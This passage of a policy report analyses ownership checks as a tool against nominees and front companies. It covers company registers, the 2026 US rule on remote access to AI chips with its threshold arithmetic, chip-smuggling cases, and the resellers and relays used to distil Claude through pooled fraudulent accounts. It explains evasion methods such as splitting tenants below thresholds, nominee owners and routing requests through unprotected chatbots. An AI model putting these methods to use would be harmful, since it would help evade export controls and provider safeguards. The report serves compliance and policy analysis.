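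The main limitation for nominees is that a firm counted as compliant if it asked the customer for certified identification. A customer with a willing nominee would have sent the nominee's notarised passport, and the firm would still have counted as compliant. Even if all the firms had complied, the results would not have shown how many would then form a company for a nominee. To test that, researchers would have to send real people with real documents, acting for a concealed principal, and see which questions exposed them. That would be much more expensive and would raise legal and ethical problems, since the volunteers would probably have to sign false statements.

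### What happened when cash buyers had to name owners

Before it wrote the real-estate rule, FinCEN tried requiring disclosure in selected areas. Starting in 2016, it ordered title insurance companies, which insure buyers against defects in ownership, to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes in cash. The orders first covered Manhattan and Miami-Dade County and later spread to other areas. Because the orders started at different times in different areas, economists could compare sales in places with and without one.

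*Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) found that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70% after the orders, and took this as a sign that many of these buyers had wanted anonymity. *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2022), which drew on the gradual spread of the orders to more counties, found little effect. It suggested that buyers had little to fear, because the government did not appear to check the reports or punish false ones.

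The two studies disagree widely, and the later one covers more of the programme. Neither result would measure the number of nominees. Suppose company purchases in a county fall from 100 a month to 30. The missing 70 buyers may have gone elsewhere or bought in their own names, but some may have taken a mortgage or asked a cousin to buy the house. The cousin would appear in the sales records as an ordinary individual buyer, so the fall would look like a success. If purchases stay at 100, every buyer may be reporting honestly, or some may be reporting a nominee.

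Researchers could test this more closely by tracking the homes instead of the buyers. They could look for individuals who pay cash for a house far beyond their apparent means and then transfer it to a company within a year, just as lenders can search the deeds for a straw buyer who has transferred her title. This would miss a cousin who keeps the title, but it would show whether some organisers had simply started buying in an individual's name first and moving the house into a company afterwards.

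### Errors in the British register

Britain's register is public, so outsiders can search all of it for entries that make no sense. When Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, did this for *The Companies We Keep* (2018), it found about 4,000 listed owners who were under two years old. Five people between them were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies. Many other companies named a foreign company as their owner where the law required a person.

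Some of these will be typing errors, such as a company's founding date entered as an owner's date of birth, but they still show that nobody was checking. Identity verification should catch most of them, and an automated check of birth dates could have caught the owners listed as infants in 2016.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) examines a newer British register, which covers overseas companies that own land. Overseas companies held about 152,000 properties in England and Wales, and for 71% of these the public still could not find essential information about the beneficial owners. Most of the gaps came from the design of the law rather than from companies that broke it. For instance, the register did not publish the details of people behind trusts, so an organiser could lawfully hide behind a trust instead of paying a nominee.

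Audits like these find missing and impossible entries, but they would not flag a 43-year-old nominee with a real address and one company. A register could therefore pass every such test and still be full of nominees. These audits also can't easily measure what share of plausible entries is false. To estimate that, investigators would have to take a random sample of companies and investigate each one using bank records and interviews, much as tax authorities do in random audits.

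Registers are better at finding nominees who work in bulk. One person listed as the owner of 1,200 companies is probably lending his name or selling ready-made companies, and either is worth asking about. A complete register would show all 1,200 companies together, whereas a single bank would see only the few that opened accounts there. An organiser can avoid this pattern by using each nominee once, but he then has to find and pay 1,200 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

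## Applying ownership rules to cloud computing and AI models

FinCEN never planned to open its ownership database to cloud and AI providers, and for years US law did not require those providers to ask who owned a customer. Two proposals, in 2023 and 2024, would have made the rules for cloud providers more like those for banks. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also concerns ownership, but depends on where a company has its headquarters rather than which individuals own it.

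### Two proposals for cloud providers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme based on the amount of computing a customer uses. Government and industry would agree on a threshold that covered only developers of the most advanced AI models, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would allow more precise export controls than limits on chip sales.

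The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal set no minimum size for identity checks. *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan et al., 2024) explains that it covered almost any service on which customers run their own software, including free trials. The proposal defined a company's beneficial owners as individuals who owned or controlled at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks. A provider that broke the rules would have faced a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

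The control test was stricter than the one for banks, which need to identify only one manager. If five people each held 20% of a company and a sixth gave the orders, the sixth would have counted as a beneficial owner. But Bombach and colleagues listed the meaning of "substantial control" among the proposal's main ambiguities and questioned whether the 25% threshold was feasible for cloud providers.

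The proposal's larger weakness was that its checks covered only foreign customers. An organiser abroad could have recruited an American to open the account, as the North Korean workers recruited Americans to hold their jobs. Once the provider had confirmed that she was American, it would have had no duty to find out whether she was acting for someone else. Americans would still have faced some checks, because a provider has to check everybody to some extent to find out who is foreign.

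Commerce had not finalized the proposal by January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the part that would have made providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The 2021 order behind the identity checks remained in force. When the department acted on remote access in November 2026, it amended the export regulations instead, so the duty falls first on whoever supplies the chips.

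### What the November 2026 rule requires

Export controls had not previously covered renting computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009 that providing this capacity over a network was outside the export regulations and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia.

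In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going, as *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The new rule applies this headquarters test to the chip buyer's customers.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement depends on "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to or for such a company. Indirect access counts, and BIS will review applications case by case. The data centre can be anywhere, since the requirement depends on its customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres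 in the embargoed countries.

A data centre can also come under the rule after the chips arrive, if it starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold. Its owner or operator may then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

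Under the export regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier that never asks about a data centre's tenants is therefore taking a risk. If it asks, receives a plausible false answer and has no reason to doubt it, the supplier probably lacks knowledge in the legal sense and so needs no licence. A bank that accepts the clerk Lee as a company's owner is in much the same position.

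BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries. They have to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This check is wider than the licence test. A fund in Shanghai with a 10% stake in a tenant would not normally be its ultimate parent, so the stake alone would not trigger the licence requirement. The data centre should still find the stake and ask whether the fund has other influence over the tenant, for example through a loan or a right to appoint directors.

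The licence requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. The exception depends on how the computing is used, which ownership records don't show. Suppose a Chinese shopping site openly rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia for product recommendations and uses 2,000 of them at night to train a language model. The data centre knows who the customer is and who owns it, but it also has to know what the chips are doing to apply the exception correctly.

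A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed every month (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption may give organisers a reason to set up a front company with an American headquarters, and companies formed in the United States no longer have to tell FinCEN who owns them.

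### How many chips the threshold allows

The rule treats a volume of computing as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. To get a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

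**989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP**

The threshold applies to the total for all the chips to which the Chinese companies have access:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

A newer chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold. The number of chips a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence will keep falling as chips get faster, unless BIS raises the limit.

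An order of 760 chips is small by the standards of the 2023 proposals. Heim and Egan supported checks on customers using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. At 10^15 operations a second each, 760 chips would need more than four years at full speed to reach that threshold. The order is still large in financial terms, costing about $1.6 million a month at the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

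TPP measures speed, not total work, so the threshold alone does not account for how long a customer rents. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for a day is far above the threshold and uses 240,000 chip-hours. One that rents 700 for two years stays below it and uses about 12.3 million chip-hours, or 51 times as much. The 700 chips could not train the largest models in a reasonable time, but they could train many smaller ones or run a finished model for paying customers.

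A customer might also try to stay under the limit by renting in several places. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 600 H100s in Johor (about 9.5 million TPP) and 500 in Jakarta (about 7.9 million), the chips need a licence if the two sites are linked, because the total is 17.4 million, but neither site exceeds the limit if they are separate.

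Splitting a training run between sites is difficult, because a network fast enough to do it may well make the sites count as linked. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can answer different requests. The provision should therefore work better against large training runs than against a company that only needs many chips to serve its users.

### Three tenants with one hidden parent

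Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has three tenants, registered in Singapore, Dubai and Ireland, and each rents 300 H100s. They have different directors and say they are independent, but a company in Shenzhen controls all three. Each tenant has 4.74 million TPP, and together they have 14.22 million, which is above the threshold.

| What the data centre finds out | TPP it would count | Over the threshold? |
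|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the parent | 0 | No |
| The parent of one tenant | 4.74 million | No |
| The parent of two tenants | 9.48 million | No |
| The parent of all three | 14.22 million | Yes |

The data centre could discover that two tenants have the same undisclosed parent and still conclude that nobody needs a licence. But that discovery is a serious red flag about the third tenant, and a data centre that does not then look into the third tenant risks a finding that it deliberately avoided the facts.

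Whether the rule counts unrelated customers together is less clear. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to computing supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that three unrelated Chinese tenants would also count together. But BIS's summary of the licence requirement refers to "an entity", which could mean that each tenant is counted separately. In that case a common parent matters most, because the data centre would be supplying all 900 chips for a single company if the tenants shared one.

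Whether the data centre can find the parent company in Shenzhen depends on how that company hid its control. If it owns the tenants through a chain of holding companies, the data centre can demand a chart of the whole group, with documents for every link, and refuse to rent without one. Adding layers does not help the parent escape the rule, as it could under a test that multiplies the shares held at each layer, because the rule is based on which company is at the top. But if each tenant's only shareholder is a local resident who has secretly agreed to follow instructions from Shenzhen, the chart will be false because it omits the parent, even though it is short and has a document for every link.

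### Two other ownership tests

The US government's Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters generally cannot supply with controlled goods without a licence. A listed company could once avoid this restriction by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, before it turned to remote access, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). BIS adds together the stakes of multiple listed owners, as Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, points out. This method resembles the Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions.

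This affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and in exchange China agreed to suspend export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027, so exporters do not know whether they will need the ownership data in a month.

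Under the affiliates rule, an exporter could be liable even if it did not know who owned its customer. *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that BIS warned companies of this strict liability when it issued the rule. BIS also called a significant minority stake or shared board members a red flag that exporters should resolve, while acknowledging that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries. The remote-access licence, by contrast, depends on knowledge, so a careful exporter deceived by a nominee would break the affiliates rule but probably not the remote-access rule. Strict liability gives exporters a stronger reason to keep investigating who owns their customers, but it also punishes some who could not have found out.

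The other test is Anthropic's September 2025 ban on access to its AI models for customers with majority owners from China and other barred countries.

These tests can give different results for the same company. Suppose a joint venture has its headquarters in Dubai. Two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of it, and Emirati investors own the other half.

| Test | What it depends on | Result for the joint venture |
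|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | People with at least 25% or substantial control | Depends on who is behind the 30% stake |
| Remote-access rule | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Probably no licence needed |
| Affiliates rule, if it returns | At least 50% in the hands of listed companies | Licence needed |
| Anthropic's ban | Majority ownership from a barred country | Not barred on the share count, since 50% is not a majority |

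Under the headquarters test alone, the joint venture could currently rent chips without a licence, even though its Chinese shareholders might use everything it produced. A company can design its ownership around such rules without using a nominee or making a false statement to any provider.

### Front companies in the chip trade

The best-known recent case is Megaspeed, which *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) calls a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in South-East Asia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025.

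Renting to Alibaba was generally legal at the time, as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. When *New York Times* reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba had also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. A calculation of share ownership would leave out this loan, but a creditor that can take over a business after a missed payment may have more influence than a shareholder with a 25% stake.

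US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. The smuggling dispute may never be settled in public, but it is separate from the rentals, which nobody needed to hide.

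Under the new rule, rentals above the threshold would themselves need a licence. Megaspeed's ownership would matter less, because Alibaba is a Chinese company regardless of who owns the data centre's servers. Anyone evading the rule would have to hide who the tenant is.

The Super Micro case involves a simpler kind of front. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Grunewald, servers worth some $2.5 billion or more reportedly went to OBON, a company in Bangkok. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Asking OBON where it planned to run the servers could have exposed this problem, which a list of its shareholders would not have revealed.

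According to Grunewald, most of the alleged smuggling cases involve an obscure buyer with no evident use for so many chips, yet the sale goes ahead. In one example, Chinese financing filings describe banned servers passing from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller to a drone distributor, which rented them to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings. A mortgage lender would recognise a similar warning sign in an applicant whose income doesn't fit the job. Much of the evidence comes from press reports and allegations that no court has tested, so it is more useful for learning what a front might look like than for estimating how many exist.

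### Where an ownership test works

Ownership tests work best on ordinary corporate groups. A large company normally wants clear ownership of its subsidiaries so that courts will enforce it. Its published financial statements often list them, and banks and tax authorities hold further records. If the company puts a subsidiary in a nominee's name, it risks losing whatever the subsidiary owns. For example, a nominee who controls the cloud account used to train a $50 million model could keep a copy of the model, and the hidden owner could hardly sue without revealing the arrangement. Some companies will take that risk, but they can't evade the test and keep secure ownership.

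Ownership rules also suit large contracts. A customer who rents 760 H100s for a year at $3 per chip-hour pays about $20 million. If lawyers and investigators charge $20,000 to trace the customer's owners, that adds 0.1% to the price. Such contracts usually take weeks to negotiate, which leaves time to trace the owners, and the provider can require the customer to report any change of ownership.

For some chip exports, the US government already requires more than the owner's name. A January licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The company receiving the chips must also use rigorous KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. These requirements help identify the actual users, but the list will be only as accurate as the information the data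 centre gets from its tenants.

A headquarters test also works for companies with widely spread ownership, which a test of human owners cannot handle. Suppose an internet company based in Shanghai has a million shareholders, and the largest holds 8%. Under the 25% test for banks, nobody counts as an owner, and the bank records one manager. The passports of the manager and the largest shareholder would be little help in deciding whether the company should have advanced chips. Under the headquarters test, the company's base in Shanghai settles the question immediately, for the company and all its subsidiaries.

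It is also fairer to individuals. A rule based on human owners would have to specify which owners were a concern, and nationality would be the obvious but crude criterion. A Chinese citizen who founded a start-up in Toronto and runs it from there would fail a nationality test, but she passes the headquarters test as long as no company above hers in the ownership chain is in a listed country. The provider also doesn't need to collect and store her passport for this purpose, which would expose it to theft.

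The headquarters test also has a weakness, because a company can move. If the founders of a Beijing laboratory set up a parent company in Singapore and transfer the shares to it, the group's records will show a Singapore parent. Officials may check where the directors live and make decisions, and a Singapore office with two employees would be unlikely to convince them. But if most of the managers move too, it becomes hard to say whether the company has evaded the rule or simply relocated. A list of the people who ultimately own the company would at least show that the same people still own it.

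### Where it fails

An individual has no shareholders or ultimate parent company. If an engineer rents 200 chips in her own name for a laboratory in Shanghai, a provider that applies only the ownership test has no ownership records to check.

Companies can hide the same relationship in a side agreement. The Malaysian engineer in the earlier example owns his company outright, but the laboratory may have a contract to receive the trained model, an option to buy the company for one dollar, or just an understanding that he will get future business only if he follows its instructions. Lowering the ownership threshold from 25% to 10% would reveal none of these arrangements. A provider would do better to ask the engineer who is paying for the work, who will send the programs and who will receive the results, and to have him sign his answers.

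Short rentals leave too little time to investigate a customer's owners. If a new customer wants 800 H100s for 48 hours, the bill is about $115,000. The $20,000 investigation would add 17%, and the job would probably finish before the investigators did. A provider can check owners beforehand and allow only approved customers to rent at that size, as a bank checks owners when it opens an account, before it lends. This is sensible for regular customers, but the provider would lose some new ones.

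Ownership rules are even harder to apply to AI models, because useful amounts of access are cheap. Anthropic's ban has no minimum size equivalent to 760 chips, so in principle it covers a company that spends $50 a month. The registration number that Anthropic collects from a business may lead to a public list of shareholders, but many registers do not publish one. Tracing the owners of every small customer would cost far more than those customers pay. For most of them, Anthropic therefore has to rely on the customer's own answers and any later evidence of a Chinese connection. The ban is still useful against a large Chinese group that wants to use Claude openly through an overseas subsidiary.

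The ban also has little effect on an employee who uses a personal subscription at work, since the subscription has no corporate owner. Checking who owns a reseller does not reveal who its customers are.

### Objections from industry

The remote-access rule's first effects were abrupt. According to *No Red Flags*, an analysis from a chip research firm (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Much of this could hurt businesses with no hidden Chinese customers, since a bank may find it easier to stop lending in Malaysia than to investigate every borrower's tenants.

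*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published four days before the announcement, supported some restrictions on China but warned that poorly designed ones damage US interests. For example, customers who face long waits for American chips could buy Chinese ones or build their data centres without US suppliers. Defenders of the rule can reply that it is not a ban, because it has a threshold, an exception for recommender systems and case-by-case licensing. That is a reasonable answer if BIS decides quickly. If applications take a year, the licence requirement will be little different from a ban for a data centre operator with loans to repay.

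Another complaint is about fairness. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the Malaysian data centres were mostly part of a system the US government chose, for good reasons. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support his argument, since companies that relied on them had grounds to think renting was lawful. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the closing of loopholes that China "has been exploiting for years", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). These views are compatible, because a government may close a lawful route once it sees how rivals use it, but doing so doesn't make earlier users guilty of anything. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which are harder to defend than a change that applies only to the future.

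BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so companies could not comment before it took effect, but they can do so until 19 January 2027. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. There is a case for acting first, because advance notice might have prompted companies to rush chip shipments. But a consultation could have clarified how to add tenants together and when two data centres are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

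Smaller data centres may also object that the rule expects them to find owners whom governments cannot find. BIS acknowledged that ownership data was poor when it issued the affiliates rule. The knowledge standard partly answers this objection, because a data centre that investigates properly but is deceived should not need a licence it had no reason to seek. BIS could help by specifying which documents and questions are enough. Without that guidance, operators may refuse any tenant with a Chinese director out of caution, or carelessly accept a signed form as due diligence.

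The rule also leaves a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. A Chinese company can rent computing there in its own name, with its ownership fully disclosed. If the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, the location of the data centre makes no difference. BIS could defend the gap by arguing that American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas and cut it off more easily than one in Johor.

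## Resellers and pools of accounts

An organiser can use thousands of AI accounts without recruiting thousands of nominees, because unauthorised resellers already hold pools of accounts and sell the use of them. A laboratory, a student or a criminal can pay the reseller without ever dealing with the provider, which receives their requests under the name on one of the pooled accounts.

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Resellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

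### What each party can see

The reseller runs a relay, a server known in China as a transfer station. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) explains that the relay pools accounts and gives each customer a separate key, so the provider sees only the relay.

Suppose a reseller has 200 accounts and 1,000 customers, who each send 40 requests a day, and the relay spreads the requests evenly. Each account then sends 200 requests a day from many different people. If one customer wants help with a cyberattack, his 40 requests go out through 40 accounts, and the provider sees one odd request in each. If the provider bans those 40 accounts, he can continue through the other 160. If it finds and bans the whole pool, it stops him only until the reseller buys more accounts, and it also cuts off the other 999 customers.

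Several businesses usually share the work. Qian describes merchants who collect accounts, other suppliers who provide phone numbers and payment cards, a relay operator who sells access, and smaller resellers who buy from the operator wholesale. Most of them never deal with each other directly. The merchant may know who passed the identity check but not who uses the account. The operator knows who is paying and can read every request, but may know nothing about the person whose name is on the account. The provider has that name and can read the requests, but cannot tell who wrote them.

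Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would not have led Anthropic to the laboratory.

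Much resale is lawful. Cloud platforms sell AI models by agreement with the developers, and routing services such as OpenRouter offer many models through one connection. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these from "shadow APIs", which sell access on their own credentials, get around regional bans and do not publish where they send requests. The two cannot be told apart by their software. Willison (2026) notes that the relay programs resellers use are mostly legitimate products, which a company might install to spread work across its own keys.

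### The disclosures of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

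OpenAI had made similar claims the week before, in a memorandum to the House committee on China, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter of 10 June to two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

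That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer who uses Claude to write code can easily exceed that, so a typical account in the pool may not have looked unusually busy.

In September Anthropic reported on campaigns by seven laboratories since February.

| Laboratory | Period counted | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
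| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| SenseTime | No figure | No figure | Bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | Ran its own relay through a shell company |

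The totals can't be used to rank the laboratories because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so they can't be added together. The later count's daily average is about two and a half times that of the earlier one, which could mean that the campaign grew or that Anthropic had traced more of it.

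When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A single account can therefore have several hidden users who compete with each other, and finding one does not identify the rest.

### When the laboratory never needs an account

According to Anthropic, some of the September cases involved companies relaying their customers' requests, rather than a nominee fronting for one hidden user. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. The customers included an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests exposed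 internal code and working passwords.

Either the engineer or Moonshot could be considered the actual user. The engineer wrote the requests and received the answers, but Moonshot chose to send them to Claude and kept copies. Even if Anthropic had learned the engineer's name, it would still not have known about the distillation.

SenseTime bought its transcripts from intermediaries, such as applications and routing services, that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Those users could all have been honest customers with genuine passports. In May, Qian had described this trade as something Chinese developers asserted but nobody had verified, and explained why it would make access so cheap. Relays charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, and some developers told her that the operators made their money from the logs rather than the fees.

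MiniMax's relay seems to have combined the two businesses. The shell company that ran it had no obvious links to MiniMax and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that the relay's purpose was to collect exchanges for training. That is reasonable, although a relay might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

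### The government's advisory

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI developers. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. All except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

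The advisory lists more ways to access the models than Anthropic's reports do. Requests go through model developers' own APIs, cloud providers, transfer stations and aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which costs less than paying for each request. The agencies give advice on detecting suspicious accounts. They also recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare records.

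At least one passage contains a mistake, the claim that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list of models must be wrong. The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. Scale alone can't show that, because a company might collect millions of exchanges and gain little from them.

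### What kinds of account are in the pools

Anthropic uses "fraudulent account" for accounts with quite different histories, and each would need a different control.

| Kind of account | How it joins a pool | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Willing nominee | A recruited person passes the check for a fee | Finding out who uses the account |
| Stolen identity | Someone registers with another person's details or card | A live selfie, or a complaint from the victim |
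| Stolen key or password | A thief takes over a real customer's access | Keys that expire quickly, or the customer noticing the bill |
| Invented identity | Someone registers with made-up details | Checking documents against official records |
| Shared subscription | A subscriber sells spare use, or a reseller divides up a plan | Limits on sharing |

Willison, summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, mentions relays that send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots instead of pooled accounts. The account then belongs to a business that doesn't know its chatbot is being used this way.

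No source gives the size of each group. Qian could not establish what share of accounts used stolen cards. Anthropic mentions false identities, fake or stolen cards and stolen keys, but gives no breakdown, so the 24,000 accounts it reported may include thousands of willing nominees or almost none.

Some hints suggest that invented identities were common. Alibaba's first pool relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which anyone can get without a nominee. In February Anthropic said that fraudsters had most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and that it had tightened checks on all three. Most customers did not have to show an identity document, so a reseller had little reason to pay for a real person's identity.

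If providers checked every customer's identity, resellers would have to pay people to act as nominees. At 5,000 roubles each, a price reported in Russia, 25,000 nominees would cost 125 million roubles. That is about 4 roubles, or a few US cents, for each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, which a large technology company could afford. Finding 25,000 willing people would be harder than paying them, and the supplier would have to find more after every mass ban. Universal checks would therefore make the pools smaller, but nominees would hold a larger share of the accounts in them.

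### What independent researchers found

Researchers can use academic papers to study the market without relying on AI companies. Zhang and colleagues started with papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with published code, 92 used commercial models through an API, and 21 of those (23%) sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, noted any new services, and repeated the search until they found no more.

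The study's final sample included 17 services and 187 papers. Journals or conferences had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access to some models is restricted. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the study.

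The researchers then tested three of the services in depth, though Qian's article says they audited all 17. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Of 24 model connections they tested, 11 failed a check for the advertised model's characteristic patterns in the answers. This is good evidence that some sellers substitute cheaper models. The 23% applies only to researchers who published their code and doesn't measure how common shadow APIs are among businesses or hobbyists.

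*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a November study, covered more services and newer models. The team bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and compared the answers with official ones. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price behaved differently from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference. When the team retested 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a warning.

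The team also found that four relays returned instructions to use software tools that the customer had switched off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request, and one of these billed for the extra tokens. The team found no harmful insertions in 3,332 answers. It chose relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so the sample is weak evidence about sellers who take yuan.

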